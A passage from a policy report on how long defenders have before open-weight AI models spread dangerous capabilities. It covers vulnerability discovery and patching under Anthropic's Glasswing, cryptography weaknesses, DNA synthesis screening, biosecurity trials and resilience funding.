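- When the clock stops. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. The lag then grew by a day each day, because no better open model appeared. Moonshot had been selling access since 23 October, as Willison noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), and counting to that date gives only 52 days.
- What counts as catching up. Edwards and Emberson found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026. They treated an open model as level with a closed one unless the closed one was significantly better. When they required the open model to have the higher score, the lag became six months.
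- Whether developers could see the tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and puts open models four to six months behind on public ones but eight to ten on private ones. Edwards and Emberson suggest that open-model developers may tune their models more aggressively to public tests.

The two headline figures are also from different dates. Lee and Barry published theirs in October, before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were available, so the cyber lag may have shortened since.

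All of these estimates measure the lag from when a closed model becomes visible to outsiders. Companies often have stronger models that they have not released, and Raschka warns that they may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a company had such a model two months before selling it, a three-month lag would actually be five. Those two extra months would only help defenders if the company warned them or gave them access. Otherwise, hospitals and software firms would carry on as before, even though the capability existed and somebody could steal it. Hidden models are a bigger problem for anyone trying to track the frontier, because the best public model is often weaker than the best unreleased one.

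The measured lag is the time until anyone can download a model with the capability. A foreign state with a good AI laboratory may get the capability sooner, without waiting for public weights.

### Comparing the buffer with the work

Suppose, for illustration, that defenders protect half of the remaining vulnerable systems every four months. After *t* months, the protected share is 1 − 2^(−*t*/4).

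| Time available | Share protected |
|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 23% |
| 3 months | 41% |
| 7 months | 70% |
| 9 months | 79% |
| 12 months | 88% |
| 17 months | 95% |

If defenders have three months, the shorter of the measured lags, they protect 41 per cent of systems before the capability spreads. With seven months, the top of the cyber range, they protect about 70 per cent. A forecast six months ahead of the first demonstration would extend three months to nine and raise the share to 79 per cent, while a two-week delay would extend three months to three and a half and raise it only to about 45 per cent. On these numbers, good forecasting helps far more than the kind of delay Z.ai tried, provided that people act on the forecast. If defenders spend the first two of three months deciding what to do, they protect only 16 per cent.

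Real patching does not follow such a neat curve. The share of systems protected also does not measure how much harm is prevented, because attackers who can search for unprotected targets will find them. The slowest organisations to update may also be the ones that matter most, such as a hospital with old equipment and no security staff.

A fix protects users only once they have installed it. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that developers had published but not yet shipped to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each. Publishing a fix can therefore start a second, much shorter period in which defenders must get it to users before attackers exploit the flaw.

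### What happens when progress speeds up

A three-month lag today could shrink if AI progress speeds up. Suppose open models always trail by 3.5 points on a capability index that rises 14 points a year. They are then a quarter of a year, or three months, behind. If progress doubles to 28 points a year, the same gap lasts only six weeks, and defenders in the earlier illustration would protect 23 per cent of systems in that time instead of 41 per cent.

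Progress shows signs of speeding up. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch's general index in November, above the earlier trend. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had scored 159 in April. If the two scores are comparable, the gain is 15 points in under seven months, close to the doubled speed in the example, although two models are weak evidence of a trend.

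If open models instead trail by a fixed time, faster progress does not change how long defenders have. Either pattern is plausible. A developer that is short of chips might stay a fixed amount of capability behind, while one that copies published methods might need about the same number of months however fast the frontier advances.

The average gap between open-weight and state-of-the-art models does not settle how much time defenders get. Emberson (2025), in *Open-weight models lag state-of-the-art by around 3 months on average*, found a gap of three months and seven points. By May 2026, Edwards and Emberson put it at four months and eight points, with an uncertainty range of seven to eleven points.

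Other measurements suggest that the time lag is not constant. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb reports that it peaked near ten months with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, then fell to between two and three and a half months. AISI found that the lag in cyber capabilities shrank from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months for models from spring and early summer 2026. The closed frontier was advancing quickly as this lag shrank, so a fixed capability gap could explain the change, but so could open developers catching up.

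Figures from Mozilla, which campaigns for open-source AI, suggest that open models are catching up with closed ones. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of task, in human working time, that they can complete with a 50% success rate. It estimates that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, with open models 4.4 months behind. If both trends continued, open models would draw level in about 11 months, though a fitted curve seems weak evidence for that forecast. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could instead pull further ahead by training their models directly on user feedback.

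So far, the lag before a capability spreads has not been constant, whether measured in time or in capability. It changes abruptly with single releases, and a few companies decide when those happen. Raschka's figures for the lag at release include 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, with no obvious trend. A defender who plans around the average could easily be wrong by two months in either direction.

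Faster progress makes the defender's job harder even if the lag stays at three months. At 28 points a year, attackers' models improve by seven points in that time instead of 3.5, so each round of defences has to cope with twice as much new ability. Faster progress would also give defenders with access to the best closed models a bigger advantage over attackers. Toner thinks this can help to some extent, but defenders still have to build the better models into tools and get people to install them.

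## Using AI to strengthen cyber defence

Cybersecurity is the most advanced test of defensive diffusion, which means getting AI tools and other protections to defenders before attackers gain the same capabilities, or at least at the same time. The field already had much of what this approach needs: researchers who look for flaws, customs for reporting them privately, and update systems that reach millions of machines. AI companies have also given some defenders early access to their strongest hacking models. If defensive diffusion works poorly in cybersecurity, it will probably do worse against threats for which none of this exists.

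### Fuzzing as a precedent

Kapoor and Narayanan base their view that flaw-finding tools favour defenders mainly on the example of fuzzing. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs and records which ones make it crash. In their 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they point out that such tools have been "superhuman" at finding flaws for years, and that anyone, including criminals, can download them. Fuzzers still became mainly defensive tools. Defenders paid for most of the work on them and could use them better, because they had deeper access to the systems they were testing.

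Kapoor and Narayanan think AI might upset the balance between cyber attackers and defenders, as earlier transitions did. When self-spreading malware was new, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

Fuzzing is a good precedent for using AI to find flaws but a weaker one for what happens after a flaw is found. When a fuzzer reports a crash, a skilled person usually has to work out whether an attacker could use it, and then write the attack. Models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview can do this too, which saves attackers work that fuzzing left to them. The owner's better access to the system also helps little if the owner never acts on what the tool finds.

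Kapoor and Narayanan warn that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are often poorly defended and will be at real risk. They call current efforts by AI companies "important but insufficient". They want organisations that cannot defend themselves to receive AI-assisted red-teaming, in which friendly experts attack a system to find its weak points. They also want rewards for reporting flaws to cover more than technology companies' products.

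### From a flaw to an installed repair

Fixing a software flaw involves finding it, confirming that it is real, reporting it to the software's maintainers, writing a patch, distributing the patch and installing it on each machine. AI has made finding flaws much faster. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found under 20 per cent of the vulnerabilities in CyberGym, an academic test, at the start of 2025 and over 85 per cent in 2026.

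Anthropic started Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to put this ability to defensive use. Companies in the project search their own software with Mythos Preview. Anthropic itself searches open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, and which often depends on a few volunteer maintainers. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for the open-source part. On 2 November they stood as follows:

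| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates produced by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without outside review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched after the report | 629 |

The outside firms had reviewed only 17 per cent of the candidates, and Anthropic said in October that it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to check them. The firms judged 94.2 per cent of what they reviewed to be real. That figure is generous because the definition in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers decline to fix.

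The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, have had a worse experience. Poireault (2026) writes in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that curl's Daniel Stenberg received 45 reports and had assessed 34 of them by early November. Nineteen were not vulnerabilities, and six were real but minor.

Even when a flaw is real, Claude tends to overstate its severity. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5 per cent of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*).

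In October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that sends maintainers who ask for them reports that no human has reviewed. This avoids the shortage of reviewers at Anthropic but leaves maintainers to check the reports. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) describes the service as built for projects that already keep up with serious reports, and acknowledges that many projects are overwhelmed. The maintainers who most need help are therefore the least able to use it. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic as early as May to slow its disclosures, according to longform.social.

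Waiting to report a flaw also risks someone else finding it first. By September, somebody had patched 18 of the published findings before Anthropic reported them. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) cites a later jump in duplicates, from two to more than 1,600, as further evidence that others are finding the flaws first. But Anthropic calls a finding a "duplicate" when it matches another of Anthropic's own findings, so the jump mostly reflects poor sorting.

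Anthropic's public ledger, which VulnCheck relies on, marks 217 flaws as fixed and 4,866 more as reported to maintainers. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that Anthropic's higher figure of 629 covers any patch that appeared after a report, whether or not the maintainer replied. The ledger also shows slower progress, gaining 15 fixes between the September and November updates while the broader count rose from 421 to 629.

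Even at the faster rate of roughly 100 a month, maintainers would need more than three years to patch the other 4,458 reported findings. Some of those reports are wrong or trivial and will never need a patch, and many are only weeks old. Neither count includes the fixes that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make in their own products, which could be the larger part of Glasswing's benefit. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which may explain its harsh tone.

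Organisations repairing their own code seem to move much faster. Techzine reported in May that business customers had used another Anthropic product, Claude Security, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) describes a similar effort inside Anthropic. An internal "issue" may be much smaller than a vulnerability in public software, but the difference in speed is plausible. A company can assign paid staff to its own systems, whereas Anthropic can only send a report and a suggested patch to a volunteer, who still has to check that the patch doesn't break anything for other users.

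Large software suppliers are releasing more security fixes, more often. Anthropic reported in May that one release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, contained over five times as many patches as usual. Oracle has moved from quarterly to monthly patches, according to The Next Web. Krebs on Security reported in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any full year before 2026, and that the company credits language models for the volume.

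But a defender facing an update with 1,000 fixes cannot tell from the number how urgent it is, because some flaws are much easier to exploit than others (Wilson, 2026, *Bug count sounds impressive... but means little*). *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) advises security teams to prioritise flaws by whether attackers are using them, whether the affected system is exposed and how much the organisation depends on that system.

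Installing patches has become slower. Tenable (2026), citing the latest edition of Verizon's yearly study of data breaches, reports that the median time to patch rose from 32 days to 43. In 31 per cent of the breaches studied, attackers got in by exploiting a flaw.

Attackers can exploit a newly disclosed flaw within days. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that after an AI agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust software, Google saw one group exploiting it within four days of its disclosure and five more within seven. An organisation that took 43 days to patch would have been exposed to the quickest group for more than five weeks. A US government directive now recommends patching the most dangerous flaws in as little as three days.

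Faster discovery also makes it harder to decide when to publish a flaw. Anthropic currently gives maintainers 90 days before publishing. From January 2027, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts this to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, because other models are increasingly likely to find a bug that one model can find. Once a patch exists, Anthropic will wait 30 days instead of 45 before sharing full technical details. If the 43-day median applied to these patches, more than half of organisations would still be unprotected when Anthropic shared the details. Anthropic will agree longer timetables for software that is hard to update, such as that in critical infrastructure. This is sensible, but it leaves those systems exposed for longer to anyone who finds the same flaw.

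### Recorded and exploited flaws

The security industry gives each publicly known flaw an entry in a shared catalogue called CVE. VulnCheck's count of entries for 2026 reached 100,222 on 13 November, according to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026). A separate count gives 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the increase to AI-assisted searching. Glasswing accounts for little of it, since VulnCheck had traced only 442 entries to Anthropic by 9 November, about 0.5 per cent of the year's total.

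A longer catalogue does not in itself mean greater danger, because the flaws were already in the software and somebody has to find them before anyone can fix them. VulnCheck also says that the share attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4 per cent. At that rate, the doubling of the total would raise the number of exploited flaws from about 670 in 2025 to about 1,400 in 2026.

The actual increase is smaller than that, because the share used to be higher. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) puts it at 1.9 per cent in the first half of 2025. In all of 2025, VulnCheck added 884 flaws to its list of those known to be exploited, according to Hackread's *The Deadly 1%* (2026). It added 495 in the first half of 2026, 10 per cent more than in the previous six months, while the number of catalogue entries grew by 45 per cent, according to Garrity's *State of Exploitation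 1H-2026* (2026).

These figures suggest that AI was finding flaws much faster than attackers were using them, at least until the summer. The autumn may have been worse. If the share really was still 1.4 per cent in mid-November, and VulnCheck calculated it the same way both times, the company must have added about 900 flaws to its list since the end of June, nearly twice as many as in the first half of the year and in less time.

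A separate count by Google also shows exploitation rising. Its researchers found 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, Greig reports. The researchers think attackers may be using AI mainly to study patches and turn known flaws into working attacks, rather than to find new flaws. If so, delays in installing patches are a bigger problem than delays in discovering flaws.

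AI-found flaws don't seem unusually dangerous so far. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 that Garrity could identify, or 1.3 per cent, close to the share for all flaws. But in the first half of 2026 the median exploited flaw joined VulnCheck's list 80 days after publication, down from 120 in 2025, so many of the autumn's flaws were still too new to appear on it. The figures also leave out attacks that nobody noticed and attacks that a patch prevented. They cannot show whether AI has helped defenders more than attackers.

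### Giving vetted defenders a stronger model first

Anthropic released Mythos Preview in stages, starting with vetted defenders. It explained in April that no company had safeguards good enough to release such a model broadly. Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how access began with twelve major technology partners and later expanded to about 150 more organisations. Anthropic committed more than $100 million in usage credits for its models and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups, longform.social reports. Given the backlog of unpatched vulnerabilities, more of that support should probably have gone to the people who repair the code.

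Anthropic now varies what its model will do for different users, as well as when they get access. On 9 November it released two versions of the same underlying model, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. According to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, Anthropic had merged Glasswing with its programme for verifying security professionals a month earlier, creating three tiers of access.

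This arrangement lets defenders keep an advantage after the public release, as long as the safeguards on the public version hold. The advantage shrinks once an open-weight model with similar skills appears, which usually happens within months.

The security technologist Bruce Schneier doubts that there was much of an advantage to begin with. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he says it is "just not true" that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do, and complains that Anthropic withholds the details outsiders would need to judge its results. If Schneier is right about the model, keeping it from the public did little to hold attackers back. Anthropic's ledger partly addresses the complaint about secrecy by recording a digital fingerprint of each finding in advance. Outsiders still have to wait for the details, but once Anthropic publishes them, they can check them against the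 fingerprint.

Staged access also tends to favour organisations that are already good at security, because they can pass the vetting and act on what the model finds. A small clinic with one technician may be unable to do either. In December, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The models' safeguards were off, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra starting access. The lack of defenders makes the result a poor guide to attacks on a bank, but it is closer to conditions at the many schools and clinics where nobody watches the network.

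Outside firms can sometimes do security work for weaker organisations. Anthropic has enlisted 11 firms to bring Claude to defenders of industrial systems, according to *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026). A supplier that hosts software for hundreds of schools can install a fix for all of them at once. Where no such supplier exists, a government that wants hospitals and small agencies to benefit when AI finds flaws will have to pay for people to install the fixes, and sometimes for new equipment.

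### Proving that code lacks certain flaws

Developers can also try to rule out a whole class of flaws instead of finding them one at a time. In formal verification, they state a property of a program mathematically, for instance that it never reads memory it shouldn't, and write a proof that the code has this property. A separate program checks every step of the proof. The proof covers every input within its stated limits, whereas a fuzzer can try millions of inputs and still miss one that triggers a flaw.

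Writing such proofs has historically taken experts years. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that, in a joint project with Theorem, Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries (packages of code that other programs reuse). In some cases Claude first had to patch bugs it had found.

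The proofs avoid much of the confirmation problem that slows Glasswing. A volunteer has to spend hours deciding whether a bug report is right, but a computer can check a proof, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it. People still have to read what the proof establishes, which may be narrow. For one library, written for RISC-V processors, the proofs show that single-threaded test programs built from it cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

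That result doesn't cover larger inputs or programs that run several threads at once, and it doesn't rule out logic errors, such as letting the wrong user open a file. If developers change the code, they have to check or rewrite the proof. A verified library protects only organisations that install it, and only against the errors the proof rules out, so an attacker with a stolen password can still log in.

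### Replacing weakened cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) does not name any algorithms or disclose the methods. The companies told the US government before making the announcement. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand future quantum computers.

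Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery is valid and concerns algorithms now in use, as The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). Three days before the announcement, the US National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the post-quantum standards.

Defenders have to wait for someone to write a fix for most software flaws, but in this case a replacement already existed, since the US government had published the first post-quantum standards in August 2024. Distributing and installing it is the remaining work, and is unusually hard. Two computers can only use a new method if both support it, so a bank cannot drop the old one while its customers' devices still need it. Some equipment has cryptography built into its hardware, and many organisations have no complete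 list of where they use cryptography.

Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to make their own switch in the first half of 2027, earlier than they had previously planned. They have plenty of money and skilled engineers, and they knew about the weaknesses before almost anyone else, yet they still expect to need months. A small water company will probably take much longer.

Keeping the methods secret gives everyone else some time, but nobody knows how much. The two companies made their discoveries separately, so another developer with a comparable model could do the same. Secrecy also makes it harder for organisations to plan, because they can't tell which systems to replace first. If the weaknesses affect encryption, attackers could copy encrypted messages now and read them once they learn the method, so a late switch would expose older secrets too.

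## Preparing for biological attacks and other emergencies

Resilience is harder to achieve against biological attacks than against hacking, because a contagious pathogen keeps spreading after the attack and no supplier can send out a fix as it can for software. Kapoor and Narayanan hope to stop attacks at the later steps, when someone who has the information still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay recommends screening DNA orders, tracking access to dangerous materials, and asking trusted experts to look for gaps in the controls with AI's help.

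*Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* supports this view. It argues that threat assessments overrate knowledge that people can write down and underrate both tacit knowledge, which comes from practice, and the difficulty of making all the stages of a weapons project work together.

Others expect AI to help with the later steps too. Chan warns in *AI risks from non-state actors* that AI could guide unskilled people through finding materials and working in a laboratory. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), which over 100 experts helped prepare, cites a study in which OpenAI's o3 model beat 94 per cent of specialists at troubleshooting virology procedures. If a chatbot can tell a beginner what went wrong, the beginner can get some tacit knowledge without hands-on experience.

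### How much AI helps novices

The most informative public test so far took place in a real laboratory. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together modeled the process of producing a virus. The researchers randomly assigned half to use the internet without AI. The other half could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with certain safety filters switched off.

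Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but no difference was statistically significant in the full sample. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the other group. People with AI also tended to get further before failing. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62.

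That range runs from a slight hindrance to more than a doubling, so the trial does not rule out an effect from AI. It does make it unlikely that the chatbots of mid-2025 could turn most beginners into competent virologists within two months. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The trial also gave everyone a fully equipped laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have had to obtain. But a determined group could spend longer than eight weeks, and models have improved a great deal since.

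Other evidence is mixed. Bengio and colleagues describe one study in which models without safeguards gave substantial help with harmless tasks that stood in for acquiring a bioweapon. Earlier studies found little or no effect, but most were small and used older models. Researchers risk breaching weapons treaties or security law if they test tasks involving actual bioweapons, and governments classify much of the relevant data. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices.

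Some sceptics say that biological risk is no more an AI risk than an internet risk. A trial by Hong and colleagues roughly supports this for beginners using mid-2025 chatbots, although its results slightly favoured AI. The claim is much less convincing for trained biologists, whom the trial did not include, and for specialised design tools, which do things that no search engine can. Researchers have used one such tool to design a heavily modified virus, though it infects only bacteria. Bengio and colleagues also cite a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3 per cent had any safeguards.

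Most of the defences below also work against natural outbreaks, so whether AI models increase the danger of an attack matters mainly for deciding whether to restrict the models.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Laboratories buy custom-made DNA from specialist companies or make it themselves on a benchtop machine. Suppliers that screen orders compare each one with a list of sequences linked to dangerous pathogens and toxins, and check who the customer is. Screening can stop someone who has instructions for making a pathogen or toxin from getting the genetic material they need, but it doesn't protect against pathogens from other sources.

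Nucleic acid screening has taken a long time to build. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), the chemical synthesis of poliovirus in 2002 alerted people to the danger, and private groups had written screening software by the mid-2000s. Suppliers could choose whether to use it. On 5 November 2026, 15 months after its own deadline, the White House issued a policy with independent checks and penalties. The policy comes fully into force in October 2027, about two decades after the first software.

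NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, confirm customers' identities, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. New machines must run only jobs that the software has authorised. Violators can lose federal funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution.

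The policy's main gap is that it does not cover privately funded buyers. A supplier that serves only them has little reason to pay for screening and can undercut competitors that screen. The policy also leaves NIST's work dependent on available funding. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), citing Science magazine, reports that Drew Endy of Stanford University doubts the money will arrive in time and that Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects a lot of extra work for biosafety officers.

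The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) could close the gap by directing the Commerce Department to regulate the security of DNA synthesis. Major American suppliers have endorsed legislation that covers the whole market. NTI wants the next Congress, which meets in January 2027, to pass a combined version of the House and Senate bills and give the department a year to write binding rules. Even on that optimistic timetable, the rules would not cover private buyers until about 2028.

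A law in one country also does not cover suppliers elsewhere. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) describes similar efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that foreign companies may adopt screening to keep access to American customers. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set a goal for more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. If the industry just met that goal, almost a fifth of suppliers would not be doing both.

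Screening software also has to keep up with AI. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) finds that recently updated tools handled AI-altered sequences well, but calls for new approaches as design tools improve.

### Detecting and slowing an outbreak

If someone releases a pathogen, health authorities first have to notice it. Disease surveillance means testing patients, sewage or travellers for signs of an unusual infection. It does not block an attack, but it lets every later response start sooner. If infections double every three days, authorities who detect the outbreak two weeks earlier face one about 25 times smaller.

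American disease surveillance is not ready for a biological attack. Harvard's Belfer Center describes outbreak detection as "too reactive", and the Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) says the national system is structurally unable to detect and respond to some classes of threat. Tests for known diseases are fairly cheap but can miss a new one, while sequencing all the genetic material in a sample costs more but can reveal an unfamiliar pathogen. Governments also have to pay for laboratories and staff in years without an emergency. The US government depends largely on states to share their health data voluntarily, so better technology alone would not produce a national warning system.

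Protective equipment works even before anyone has identified the pathogen. A respirator, a close-fitting mask that filters the air, blocks airborne particles whether they carry flu or an engineered virus. Cleaner indoor air has the same advantage and also reduces ordinary infections, so it is one of the best examples of a no-regret policy.

Governments can buy respirators now, but can't count on buying them during a pandemic. In early 2020 many countries ran short within weeks because hospitals needed masks at the same time. Stockpiled respirators also expire and need replacing. Improving ventilation takes longer because it means altering buildings one by one. In 2023 the engineering society ASHRAE published a standard for controlling airborne infection, but building owners don't have to follow it unless a local code or contract requires them to.

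Essential workers outside hospitals also need protection. Bengio and colleagues note that New York's airports reopened fairly quickly after Hurricane Sandy in 2012, but flights were delayed because road and rail disruption kept employees from getting to work. A pandemic could similarly disrupt power stations and water companies if their staff had no safe way to come in. Stockpiles that cover only doctors and nurses would leave hospitals exposed to failures in the other services they depend on.

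### Vaccines and treatments

Vaccines can prevent illness and drugs can save people who are already infected, but both usually arrive late. The first COVID-19 vaccines were authorised about 11 months after the virus's genetic sequence was published. That was exceptionally fast, but still longer than open-weight models usually take to match closed ones. So if a government waited for a dangerous biological capability to appear in a closed model before developing a medicine, the medicine would probably not be ready when the capability became widely available. The government also might not know which pathogen to prepare for.

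Broad-spectrum drugs and vaccines could solve part of this problem. Each would work against a whole family of viruses, so companies could develop and test them before an attack, and governments could stockpile them. AI may speed up the search for candidates, but people still have to test them for safety and manufacture them. Regulators can authorise a promising product in an emergency before full approval, but this saves time only if someone has already developed and tested it.

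The main gap in preparation is commercial, because a company that develops a drug for a virus nobody has caught yet has almost no customers. Governments can promise in advance to buy a successful product, but they have to keep paying for protection they hope never to use. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University thinks vaccines and hospital readiness deserve more money because DNA screening is only one of many tools.

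### What the International AI Safety Report found

Bengio and colleagues group protective measures by how they make a society resilient. DNA screening helps it resist a biological attack, outbreak detection and quarantine help it absorb one, medical stockpiles help it recover, and stronger international biosecurity rules help it adapt. The same scheme applies to other emergencies. A company hit by a cyberattack can isolate infected computers to limit the damage, then rebuild its systems from offline backups.

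The report concludes that current efforts are uneven and largely untested. Organisations have fairly mature procedures for responding to cyberattacks, but tools for detecting AI-generated content are immature. There is little evidence on how well most measures work against AI-related harm, and the report's examples come from emergencies that did not involve AI. These examples are still useful in preparing for biological attacks, since a respirator filters an engineered virus as well as a natural one. They are less useful for judging whether a health system could handle several outbreaks at once.

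The report also gives reason to doubt that defenders will benefit from AI as much as attackers do. It cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase that advantage. AI can help design a vaccine, but making and distributing it is still slow, and people have to agree to take it.

Funding for resilience is growing from a low base. Britain's AI Security Institute awarded grants worth up to £4 million in total for protecting societal systems, while private investment in generative AI reached $33.9 billion in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion pledge could increase resilience funding substantially, but resilience is only one of the causes it will support.

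### Measuring preparedness

A government could use the Societal Capacity Assessment Framework to measure whether it is becoming more resilient. Gandhi and colleagues published the framework in 2025 and tried it out on Australia. It uses indicators of three things. *Vulnerability* covers background conditions that make a society more susceptible to harm, such as poor population health. *Coping capacity* covers the means to respond and recover right after a shock, such as emergency services. *Adaptive capacity* covers longer-term measures to reduce the risk, such as public policies. For a biological attack, an assessor might look at crowded housing as a vulnerability, stocks of respirators as coping capacity, and screening laws as adaptive capacity.

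*Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) adapts the framework to companies that deploy AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with some independence. A company increases vulnerability when hospitals or power grids come to depend on its product. It increases coping capacity when it gives customers tools to detect and recover from failures, and adaptive capacity when it tests for weaknesses or publishes what it learns. The researchers tried the method on Microsoft's public documents.

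Public documents show what a company promises more reliably than what it does, and national indicators have a similar weakness. In 2019 the Global Health Security Index, which NTI helped produce, ranked the United States first for preparedness, but the country went on to record more COVID-19 deaths than any other. An index can measure a country's laboratories and plans, but it is much worse at predicting whether officials will use them well. Realistic exercises, such as timing how long a hospital takes to identify a simulated outbreak, would probably reveal more.

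Simons and colleagues also warn that "resilience" could become an empty buzzword. Technology companies have used the term to argue against regulation, and appeals to resilience can shift the burden onto people who had no say in how the technology was built. A framework that counts how companies increase vulnerability as well as how they contribute to defence makes the term harder to misuse in these ways.

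### Why firms and individuals underinvest

A landlord who installs better ventilation pays the whole cost, but many of the benefits go to people the tenants would otherwise have infected. The same is true of a DNA supplier that turns away a dangerous customer. Both therefore have a reason to spend less than would be best for society.

AI developers also have too little incentive to prevent a catastrophe, because they would bear only part of the harm if their models helped cause one. *Unleashing AI for Peace* (Pan and Cheng, 2025) compares this to industrial pollution and suggests a tax on AI products that rises with each product's measured contribution to the risk of biological and other weapons. Governments could spend the revenue on protection, and developers could reduce their tax by funding defences themselves.

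The tax would be hard to set because governments would have to calculate each model's share of the risk, and a trial with 153 people could not establish whether AI hindered novices slightly or more than doubled their success. Governments could avoid this problem by subsidising protection directly through tax credits or public purchasing, since respirators and vaccine doses are much easier to count.

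Governments would still have to decide how much to spend. Carpenter (2026) points out in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* that the US government already requires insurers to estimate the cost of hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for severe AI risks. The estimates would be rough, but finance ministries could compare them with the price of a stockpile before an emergency happens.

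## Open models and wide access to AI

Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can keep using the model even if its developer raises prices, goes bankrupt or changes its mind about the release. Narayanan and Kapoor think this independence makes a society more resilient, though they list open releases among the policies that could backfire if AI becomes superintelligent. The independence also helps attackers, even if AI never becomes superintelligent.

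### What releasing the weights changes

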